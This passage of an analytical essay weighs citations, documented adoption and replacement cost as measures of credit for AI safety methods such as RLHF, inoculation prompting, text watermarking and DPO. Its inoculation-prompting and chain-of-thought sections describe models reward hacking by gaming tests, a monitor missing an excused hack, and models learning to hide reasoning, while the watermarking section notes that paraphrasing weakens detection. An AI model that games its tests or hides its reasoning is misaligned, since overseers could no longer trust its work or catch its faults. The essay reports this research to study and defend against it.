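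Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, also warn that scores based on references can mistake interdisciplinary work for novel work. They instead measured novelty from the text of 17,783 papers and 25,305 US patents on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They extracted the names of methods, tools, datasets and metrics, then used a language model trained on scientific writing to turn each name into a list of numbers, so that related names were close together. A document scores highly if it combines names that are far apart.

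Academics' work again scored as more novel, and the difference was clearest in patents, where companies might have been expected to do well. Companies had an advantage in datasets. But the distance between two ingredients doesn't show whether combining them worked, or whether somebody had already tried it. The method also misses improvements made from familiar parts, such as showing people clips of only one or two seconds, which helped make RLHF practical.

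Two quite different methods gave the same result, which makes it more believable. But neither study looked at safety separately, and their data end in 2020 and 2022, so they cover almost nothing after ChatGPT. They are better evidence about AI research in general than about who originates safety methods now.

### When later papers cite the scaled version

Yue describes how the idea of model distillation came from a university, while much of the recognition went to a company. The technique trains a small model to imitate a large one, so that it can do a similar job with less computing. Researchers at Cornell University published the idea in 2006. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at Google used the company's speech and image data to show that it worked at scale. By May 2023, the Google paper had more than 14,000 citations.

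People tend to cite the paper they learned a method from, which is often the one that made it practical. Suppose a university group publishes an idea, a company scales it, and 1,000 later papers use the result. Of these, 900 cite only the company's paper, 80 cite both, and 20 cite only the university group's. The company's paper then has 980 citations and the university group's has 100, although all 1,000 papers depend on the group's idea.

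Some researchers would call the company's paper a breakthrough on the basis of these figures. They use a *disruption index*, which in its usual form is

D = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both it and its predecessors) / papers citing either

If the university's paper is the only predecessor, D is (900 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. The index is meant to identify work that made earlier work obsolete. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers scored 42% higher on average than academic ones. They suggest this might be because companies often introduce new network designs that replace older ones. But a paper gets the same high score if its readers never look up where the idea came from.

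Liang and colleagues found that industry teams disproportionately cite other industry teams, a pattern they call an "industry bubble", while academic teams cite industry and academic work more evenly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports that papers funded by big technology companies are more insular and more biased towards recent work. If an idea was scaled only later, a preference for recent papers favours the people who scaled it over those who had it.

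Fame has a similar effect. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, including work they did together. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more. A company's name might have the same effect, since Yue notes that AI researchers usually see company involvement as prestigious.

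One could measure this by comparing a university paper and a company paper that report the same discovery. Economists have used such "twins" to study how industry takes up research. Yue decided against them because companies influence which ideas people pursue, and comparing twins removes that influence. Removing it is an advantage when the dispute is over who gets credit for the same idea. The two sparse autoencoder papers from autumn 2023 are an obvious pair to try, although Anthropic's would deserve some extra citations for its deeper analysis.

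Very successful ideas can also become so familiar that people stop citing them, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". The originators' citation count can then level off even when most of the field depends on their work. For example, nearly everyone who trains a neural network uses backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, but most don't cite the 1986 paper that made it popular.

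Citations can also come too late to be counted. Yue counts citations over five years, as do Liang and colleagues, which is a sensible way to compare papers of different ages. But Knox and Stone published *TAMER* in 2008, so its five years were over before anyone had used human feedback to train a deep network on Atari games. The University of Toronto researchers whose 2013 idea OpenAI used in its autoencoder for GPT-4 would have had the same problem. Short windows are especially unfair to originators, because the scaling that makes an idea important may happen only after the window closes.

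### Work that companies don't publish

Citation counts tend to give companies too much credit for ideas they scaled, but can also give them too little credit for the scaling, because nobody can cite an engineer's work on a training system if the company keeps it secret.

This problem may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the eleven institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its releases to stay competitive, and note that it was also moving from pure research towards products. A fall in its published papers therefore doesn't show that it did less safety work.

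Even published work can be missing. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts on the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI but excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Anthropic described its use of sparse autoencoders to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a system card, so the same rule would exclude that work. Only four papers in the dataset dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to keep deployed systems safe.

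Citation counts overstate the contribution of ideas and understate that of engineering, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The errors also affect companies differently, since one that publishes its methods can collect thousands of citations while one that does equally good safety work in private gets none.

### The case for counting

Citation counts let outsiders apply the same rule to a university and a company without asking either for information. Other people can also check the results. For example, the AI Disclosures Project published the code for *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) and thanked a reader at Oregon State University for finding an error in the first version.

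Citation counts can also correct the judgement of a few experts. A conference rejected the distillation paper by Hinton and his colleagues, and they never formally published it elsewhere. If credit had depended on the reviewers, the paper would have received very little, but thousands of other researchers found it useful and cited it.

Citations are also evidence that other researchers have used an idea, and ideas are much of what the originator of a method contributes. Gradient routing already has citations, although no production model uses it. Conjecture cited *Toy Models of Superposition* as the reason for its own experiments, an influence that nobody could have found by looking at deployed systems.

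A citation count treats every reference alike. The 2017 RLHF paper's acknowledgement that its basic approach came from Akrour's group adds one citation to the group's total, the same as a passing mention in a list of related work. A paper that finds little use for sparse autoencoders also adds one to the total of each paper it criticizes. Anyone who reads the sentences containing the citations can see the difference. A prize committee could do this for a single method, which might mean reading a few dozen papers. Nobody could do it by hand for the 9,439 papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, so comparisons of whole institutions will probably continue to rely on totals.

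## What does adoption capture?

Adoption, meaning documented use, looks like a better measure of safety progress than citations because a company that builds a safety method into a product risks time, computing power and some of its reputation, far more than a researcher risks by citing the paper. But outsiders learn only about the uses that companies describe, and companies choose methods for many reasons besides safety.

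### Grading the evidence

Some claims of adoption are much stronger than others. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, with the strongest at the top.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published measurements from a live product | The company ran the method on real users | The measurements may concern cost or quality, not safety |
| A system card, risk report or technical report that names a model | The company used the method on that model | It rarely gives the extent or the effect |
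| A product announcement or other public statement | The company claims to use the method | It gives little detail and may go out of date |
| A research paper by the company's staff, or released code | The company got the method to work | The method may never have reached a product |
| An outsider's inference | Somebody thinks use is likely | It may be wrong |

A system card reports that Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is fairly good evidence of adoption. The only evidence for GRAM is a research paper, and no production model uses it. Nearly all evidence of adoption, even the strongest, comes from the company that would get the credit.

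### Inoculation prompting

A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer to the visible test and fails on everything else. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It can lead to *emergent misalignment*, where a model that has learned one narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting is a remedy in which trainers ask for the bad behaviour during training, then leave the request out when people use the model.

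Two teams published the idea on the same day in October 2025 and announced their papers in a joint post, *Inoculation prompting*. One team, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), published *Inoculation Prompting* and came from University College London, McGill University, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

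They then tried the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three training datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and it almost eliminated the misalignment. The wording mattered. On one dataset, made up of insecure code, a very similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code gave no protection.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* came from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who worked mostly with small open models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on coding solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write proper code. But the method could be fragile. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction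 much less effective. The team trained only on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning to later work.

Anthropic did that work in a study published in November 2025. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes the study as applying the technique to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had used the technique "in our highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the technique "a backup mitigation", secondary to checks on the training tasks and monitoring of the model's behavior in them.

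Small details elsewhere in the reports make these claims more believable. For the February report, Anthropic had a model rate every training environment for incentives to seek power, and maths problems whose prompts used inoculation scored highest. For the April report, Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would detect a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitoring missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible, so an instruction that excuses cheating can also make it harder to detect.

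The discussions of training in these reports give no figure for how much the method helped, and outside tests have had mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly every time during training but hardly ever once the researchers removed the instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems still cheated 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the test condition, and lost most of the accuracy that the training should have added. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) measured wider misbehaviour instead of cheating, and found that inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This test is the closest to Anthropic's main purpose in using the method, which is to stop bad habits from spreading.

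The protection may also be weaker than it looks. Tan and colleagues had noticed that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring broad misbehaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, inoculated with the "malicious, evil" line, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Africa and Holmes tested an improved version of the method on models trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the training instruction, one model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time. They reduced this to 0.1% by replacing the instruction with a new token that users can't type. Africa had been on Tan's team, so one of the method's originators helped to show its weakness.

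Credit is hard to divide here because Anthropic, which adopted the method, also helped originate it. Wichers's team included two Anthropic researchers, along with people from Anthropic's fellowship, MATS, and the safety organisations Constellation and Redwood Research. Anthropic would very probably have had the method without Tan's team, although Tan's paper gave other researchers a clearer account of why it works. The February report attributes the method to Anthropic's own November study, so anyone who relied on the report to decide who had the idea would probably get it wrong. That passage names neither October team, although the page links to an Anthropic write-up of inoculation prompting.

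### Text watermarking

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A watermark makes the draw depend on a secret key, so whoever holds the key can recognise the text later. Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described such a scheme in November 2022, in remarks quoted in *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*.

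*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, proposed a different scheme two months later. Before each token, the program divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities. When δ is 2, if a green token and a red one each had a 50% chance, the green one now has 88%. But if the red token had a 99.9% chance, it still has 99.3%, so the watermark rarely changes the text where only one word fits.

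Someone who can reconstruct the lists can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of human writing should contain about 100 green ones and would almost never contain 130.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced its own text watermark, SynthID, in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. Dathathri, See and colleagues published the details that October in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). They kept an existing method, used by both Aaronson and the Maryland group, of combining the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a random seed. They replaced the step that picks the next token with a knockout tournament.

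The program draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them. The key and the recent text give each token a random score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in unmarked text. If they are the same token, as happens when the model is almost certain what comes next, the match doesn't mark the text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, each with new scores, which gives the detector more evidence per token.

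Getting this into a product took further work. Companies often speed up a large model by having a small one guess the next few tokens, which the large one then checks. Dathathri and colleagues knew of no earlier research on combining this with watermarking, so they designed two ways to do it. They also sent a random share of real Gemini requests to a watermarked version of the model. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both slightly favoured the watermarked version but were well within what chance would produce. Google DeepMind now says it watermarks text from the Gemini app and website.

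This is the best evidence of adoption in any of these cases, but the live test measured the quality of the answers, not whether the watermark helped anyone identify AI-written text or prevented harm. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the watermark, that it does nothing about text from developers who don't use one, and that it is hard to enforce on open models. A student who wants to avoid detection can use another chatbot. Watermarking would probably do more good if most developers adopted it, so the value of Google's decision depends partly on what its competitors do.

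### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University, showed how to train a language model on people's comparisons without RLHF's separate reward model or its reinforcement learning. The method, usually called DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. If RLHF fully succeeded in maximizing the reward *r* while staying close to the original model π₀, the result would be

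π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is an answer, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

*Z* would be very hard to calculate because it covers every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one request, so it cancels out when they are compared. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B therefore depends only on how much training has changed the likelihood of each answer. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made A ten times as likely as before and B a tenth as likely. The difference in reward is 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, which gives a 61% chance that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the language model directly to make these predictions match people's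 choices.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as existing RLHF methods or better, with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training and much simpler programming. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, whose first models came out in April 2024. Meta wrote in its technical report that July that DPO had needed less computing than reinforcement learning on its large models and had worked better, especially at following instructions. Meta had made some changes to DPO, including adding a term that stops the preferred answers from becoming less likely during training.

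A year later, in 2025, Meta gave reinforcement learning a bigger role in training Llama 4 and kept only a light round of DPO at the end. Outsiders can't tell whether developers of the leading closed models of 2026 use DPO at all.

It is also debatable how much of this adoption counts as safety progress. DPO trains a model towards whatever people preferred, which might be a refusal to help with a crime or a more cheerful tone. Meta's stated reasons for using DPO were computing costs and performance. If Meta had trained Llama 3 on the same comparisons by reinforcement learning, the model might have been just as safe, but more expensive to produce.

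### Speed and substitutes

The table compares how long each method took to reach the products described above, and what the adopter could have used instead.

| Method | First description | Use in a product | Time taken | Available alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | Better training tasks and more monitoring |
| Text watermarking | November 2022 | Gemini, May 2024 | 18 months | Aaronson's or Maryland's way of choosing tokens |
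| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3, April 2024 | 11 months | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |

All three were adopted much faster than RLHF, which took about fourteen years, partly because companies already had suitable models and products when these ideas appeared. Inoculation prompting also needs only an extra line of text, and Anthropic's own staff had helped develop it, so the company could have started work before October. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that an idea was unusually good.

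Google had the clearest substitute, because it could have used Aaronson's way of choosing tokens instead of its own tournament method. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Aaronson's method added 0.26% to the time taken per token and Google's added 0.57%. Both preserved the quality of the text. Google's watermark was easier to detect, particularly when the model's next word was fairly predictable. Without the tournament method, Google could still have watermarked Gemini, but with a somewhat less reliable detector. Its more important contribution was probably the engineering that let any watermark run in a busy product.

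The same reasoning reduces the counterfactual credit of the people whose work Google built on. Aaronson and the Maryland group had both used the seed-generation method that Google kept, so Google could have got it from either. An adoption count would probably credit both in full, or neither if it were based only on the name on the product.

Anthropic used inoculation prompting as a backup to other defences it already had in place, so removing it would matter only when those defences failed. The backup could still be valuable, but Anthropic hasn't published what happens to the same production model without it.

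### Uses that nobody reports

A method with no documented adoption may still be in use. Anthropic's two risk reports are unusually detailed, but Anthropic says in both that it has removed some content to protect intellectual property. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* lists text watermarking at Anthropic as possible, "but no public info". Tan, who helped originate inoculation prompting, writes only that the leading labs "might apply" techniques like it.

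Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on improving models' behaviour through post-training, mostly at the large labs. It also warns that its picture is off by "some additional unknown factor" because it uses only public information. If most of these people's work is not public, adoption counts could miss much of what companies do with other people's ideas.

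The missing cases also skew toward more secretive companies, because originators can point to a company's risk reports only if it publishes them. Independent researchers who work closely with Anthropic may therefore appear more influential than academics whose ideas other developers use without disclosing it.

### What companies prefer to use

Companies favour methods that are cheap and don't make the product worse. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is "no use" if it can't run at the scale at which people use AI. Inoculation prompting needs no additional data and no change to the training objective, and DPO saves computing. GRAM, by contrast, has to be part of a model's training from the beginning, so a company would have to be fairly sure of it before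 starting an expensive run.

Ease of use matters because a safety method only protects people if developers use it. But adoption can favour a convenient method over a more demanding one that would be safer. Africa and Holmes compared inoculation with GRAFT, which uses gradient routing to delete the unwanted behaviour. On their main tasks, GRAFT let through less of the unwanted behaviour, but two of the three models also lost more of what the researchers wanted them to learn. On a coding task, GRAFT's runs on one model failed and left almost no correct code. A company could sensibly prefer inoculation today, but that choice is weak evidence about which idea will matter more once somebody has put as much effort into making deletion reliable as has gone into inoculation.

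A simple count of adoptions also treats very different amounts of use as equal. Google watermarks text for millions of people, Anthropic used inoculation in its highest-risk training settings, and Meta reduced DPO from a main training method to a finishing step, but each method would be counted as adopted once.

### Credit for stopping something

Some of the most useful safety findings give developers a reason not to do something. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* can reveal that a model is planning to cheat. If developers penalize the model for plans they find there, it may learn to hide its reasoning, and they lose the warning. This research succeeds when companies leave the reasoning alone, which adds no new component to any product.

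Anthropic's April report shows that it takes effort to avoid training on chains of thought. The company tries to avoid it, but a technical error let the reward program see chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic thinks this plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that an earlier error had affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training.

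Redwood Research could make this criticism because Anthropic had disclosed the errors. A company that had never heard of the advice, or had ignored it completely, might have disclosed nothing. The two companies would look the same in a count of adopted methods. The Google DeepMind team that compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes would also get no credit in that count, even if its results saved other groups years of work.

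### Use and benefit

The best reply to these objections is that citation counts have worse faults, since even a paper that exposes a method's limits adds to the citations of the paper that introduced it. A company's decision to use a method at least shows that people with something to lose thought it worth using, often after tests that a university couldn't run. A safety method can also make a deployed model safer without being cited, but not without being used.

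This is a good argument for giving weight to documented use, but it doesn't justify treating missing evidence of use as failure. It also applies better to methods than to findings, and it is more helpful for judging whether a method was practical than how much good it did. Google's experiment gave very convincing evidence that watermarking was practical, but it didn't show how much good watermarking did.

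Companies could make the measure much better without revealing how to build their models. They could report the outside work a method came from, the models and stages of training that used it, and the approximate share of training involved. They could also report when they stopped using a method and which practices they try to avoid. Anthropic already gives similar detail about its mistake with chains of thought, including the share of episodes and the types of task affected. For inoculation prompting, readers know only that Anthropic used the method in "highest-risk settings".

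The most valuable addition would be a comparison of results with and without the method. Google showed that a company can do this on a live product by sending some requests to each version. Testing a training method this way would cost more, because the company would have to train a second model, perhaps a smaller one. If the results are commercially sensitive, an outside evaluator could check them privately and publish only whether the method was in use and roughly how much it helped. Anthropic had already planned to share its internal auditing materials with an outside evaluator on similar terms.

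## What does replacement cost capture?

Replacement cost is what it would take to get the same contribution from somebody else. It helps estimate what a company would have done if a safety method had never existed, whereas documented use shows only that the company chose the method. The idea and the scaling have separate replacement costs, which can differ greatly.

### Finding, copying and scaling

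Replacing an idea costs much more before it is published than afterwards. Suppose testing an idea costs $10,000 and one idea in twenty works. A group can expect to spend $200,000 before it finds a method worth publishing, but anyone who reads the paper can repeat the successful experiment for $10,000. Inoculation prompting costs even less to copy, since it only adds a line of text to the training examples. The fair way to judge originators is by what it would cost people who haven't seen the answer to search for it again, because judging them by the cost of copying their work today would give them almost no credit.

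*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites historians who think structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is unusually secretive because projects are expensive and competitors can easily imitate a finished result. Teams that learned partway through a project that a rival had beaten them often built on the rival's structure.

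The replacement cost of scaling depends on who would have done it instead. A company that already had a model like GPT-3 could have matched InstructGPT's extra training fairly cheaply, but a university would have needed the model too. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest realistic replacement, which will usually be another AI company.

Sometimes money isn't enough to replace a contribution. Training sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude, for example, required access that only OpenAI and Anthropic had. But it would be odd to give a company more credit for safety research because it refused to let others do it. One way to avoid this is to compare what happened with a world where the company did no safety work but gave outside researchers access.

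### What open-source software is worth

A high replacement cost doesn't show that something is valuable. The best-known attempt to put a figure on the value of free software is a study by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou at Harvard Business School. They estimated what it would cost to write the software again. heise online's *Harvard study* explains that they couldn't multiply price by sales, because most open-source software is free and nobody has complete records of its use.

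*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. The second figure is uncertain, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The $8.8 trillion is also a replacement cost, not a measure of the benefit to users. Nagle, quoted in *questioning the value of open source software*, describes it as what companies would spend if each had to rewrite every package it uses. In practice, many companies would share the cost, buy a commercial product or do without. The software could also be worth far more to some of them than it would cost to rewrite.

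The replacement cost of a safety method depends on what would have happened without the original discovery. Suppose a method costs $1 million to find and six companies use it. Its replacement cost is $1 million if one of them would otherwise have found and published it, and $6 million if each would have had to find it alone. Neither figure shows whether the method prevented any harm. Sparse autoencoders, for example, were expensive to scale, but their benefit is still in doubt.

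### Credit as time gained

What the world loses without a contributor is the extra cost of the replacement plus the benefit people miss while they wait for it:

loss = (replacement cost − original cost) + value per month × months of delay

Suppose a group spends $2 million finding a method that is worth $1 million a month. Without that group, another would have spent $3 million and found it six months later. The loss would have been $1 million in extra cost and $6 million in benefits. When the delay matters this much more than the cost, there is a simpler formula:

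credit = value per month × months gained

This is also how Christiano and Habryka ended up arguing about ChatGPT, in weeks.

Suppose a method is worth 10 units a month once it is in use. Another group would have had the idea 9 months later, and another lab would have scaled it 3 months later. The originators get 90 units of credit and the company that scaled it gets 30.

This calculation makes several assumptions. The replacements have to be as good as the originals, and companies have to take up the later idea as quickly as they took up the first. The value per month has to stay constant. It also matters why the other lab would have taken 3 months longer. If it is simply slower, losing both contributors would delay the method by 12 months and cost 120 units, which is exactly the sum of the two credits. If it was just busy with something else for 3 months, it would have been free by the time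 the later idea appeared. Losing both would then cost only 90 units, so the credits add up to 30 too much. (The Shapley value would give the originators 75 and the company 15.)

A method's use often grows over time, so its earliest months are worth less. If the method is worth 2 units in its first month, 4 in its second and so on, a 9-month delay means losing 90 units, but a 3-month delay means losing only 12. A deadline could matter even more. If developers need a method before they release a particular dangerous model, a 3-month delay could make it too late to help, or could have no effect.

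### How long would the wait have been?

Nobody can observe the 9 months in this example, but research on simultaneous discovery suggests what is plausible. Merton, the sociologist who described the Matthew effect, thought that other people were usually close to making the same discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that researchers had independently made similar discoveries thousands of times. He called these "multiples" and took them as a sign that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's strongest version of the claim, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

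*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports him. Li and colleagues searched more than 40 million articles for papers that had independently replaced the same earlier work in later citations, and counted those papers as the same discovery. They concluded that breakthroughs are usually made independently more than once. But two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, so this method probably finds more substitutes than a company could have used.

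Studies that start from ordinary research find far fewer cases of independent discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of this happening to any one project is about 2.5%. An early version of Hill and Stein's work found that 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery.

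Clancy converts these rates into waiting times. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. With a 10% chance each year, it falls to 12%. The same reasoning can give the months gained. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant *p*, and the method would stay useful for *L* years, then on average

months gained = 12 × [1 − (1 − p)^L] / [−ln(1 − p)]

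The table applies this to a method that stays useful for five years.

| Yearly chance that somebody else finds it | Chance that nobody does within five years | Average months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 56 |
| 10% | 59% | 47 |
| 30% | 17% | 28 |
| 75% | 0.1% | 9 |

An average delay of 9 months therefore implies about a 75% chance of rediscovery each year, far higher than any rate Clancy considers. Saying that an idea was "in the air" and would have arrived within the year is thus a strong claim, though it may be true of some safety methods. Two teams published inoculation prompting on the same day, and the two autumn 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders appeared weeks apart.

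These are well-known methods, though, and important discoveries are more likely to have several discoverers. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. In structural biology, researchers can often tell in advance which proteins will matter, and more teams work on those. Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them. RLHF seems to fit, since most of the researchers Christiano talked to in 2015 thought it impractical. Its originators may have brought the idea forward by much more time than people who published a popular idea a week before their rivals.

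Scientists who can't read each other's work don't always make the same discoveries. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans hardly worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it after the Cold War ended. He learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

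### Twins and races

Simultaneous discoveries also show how people reward the same idea in different places. Bikard compares them to human twins, whom researchers study to separate the effects of genes and environment. For *Idea Twins*, he wrote a program that finds pairs of papers that later researchers often cite together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million biomedical papers. But the count is a poor measure of how common twins are, because both papers need at least five citations and the program must be able to read some of the articles that cite them.

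In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx used simultaneous discoveries to study which academic work companies notice. They found that corporate inventors tend to overlook discoveries made far from where companies in the same field do their research. A second group with the same idea is therefore a substitute only if the company would have heard of its work. If the second group is at a university far from those companies, the idea might appear 9 months later and reach a large model years after that.

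The best evidence on what happens to the loser of a race comes from the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists must deposit their results before they publish. The results usually stay confidential for two to six months. Hill and Stein looked for teams that had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, which included about 5% of all projects. Because both teams had finished, the loser would clearly have had the result without the winner.

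The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, or 44% of the total for the two. This split is much more generous to the loser than a winner-takes-all system. Measured by time gained, though, the winner contributed only the short period before the loser's result would have come out, and the loser contributed nothing. The labs' reputations also affected the split. When a well-known lab beat a relatively unknown one, it got 65% of the citations, but when the relatively unknown lab won, it got only 46%. A winner's fame doesn't increase the time gained, so citations reflect something else as well.

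People in a field may also be poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. If AI researchers are similar, their belief that somebody else was about to publish the same thing is weak evidence that they were replaceable.

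### Missing near-misses

Historical records tend to leave out people who nearly made a discovery. Researchers often abandon a project when somebody else publishes first, so they leave no paper. Others read the published result and never start. Merton also pointed out that even for famous discoveries made independently by several people, we usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. Without that number, it is hard to tell how many people it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

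AI safety has nothing like the Protein Data Bank. If a company was two months from scaling a method when a competitor announced it, the company might quietly drop the project or use the competitor's version. Outsiders would then conclude that the competitor had no close rival. When near-misses like this go unrecorded, whoever published first gets too much credit, whether they had the idea or scaled it. Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can lead to too little credit, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had.

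The time measure leaves out the value of near-misses. Merton argued that when several people make the same discovery, it is more likely to be noticed, and their agreement is evidence that it is correct. He also warned that funders who try to avoid "wasteful duplication" may leave too few people working on a problem for anyone to solve it. Funding only one of two similar safety projects makes that project harder to replace. Its originators would deserve more credit if they succeeded, but they would also be more likely to fail, which would leave the field worse off.

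### How much computing an idea takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some direct evidence on what new training methods cost. It estimates the computing used for the experiments in the original papers on 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Half would also have been possible on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip.

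All the models trained for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. Training GPT-3, also a transformer, took roughly 8,000 times as much computing. But some experiments that use little computing still need a lot of equipment. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible amount of computing, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require a full training run. One of these, ZeRO, helps to spread training across many chips, and its developers tested it on hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

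These figures understate the cost of finding the innovations. Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out many failures, and did not count the earlier research that each paper built on. Only some of the papers showed that their innovation works at scale, which can take much more computing than the first experiments. It would therefore be unfair to compare these figures with a company's whole scaling budget and conclude that ideas cost almost nothing. The figures also cover only pretraining, so they exclude RLHF and most of the other safety methods discussed here.

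Ideas are also getting more expensive to test. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing, the computing used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew by about 1.3. This implies that the cost nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, far more than the 80 GPUs in the Center for AI Safety's free cluster. University groups would then be less able to replace company researchers as a source of such ideas.

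### Automated researchers

AI systems could lower the cost of ideas again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) compared Claude's fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour with ideas from people. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared review of the literature. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw one another's scores. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. Methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities were also disqualified.

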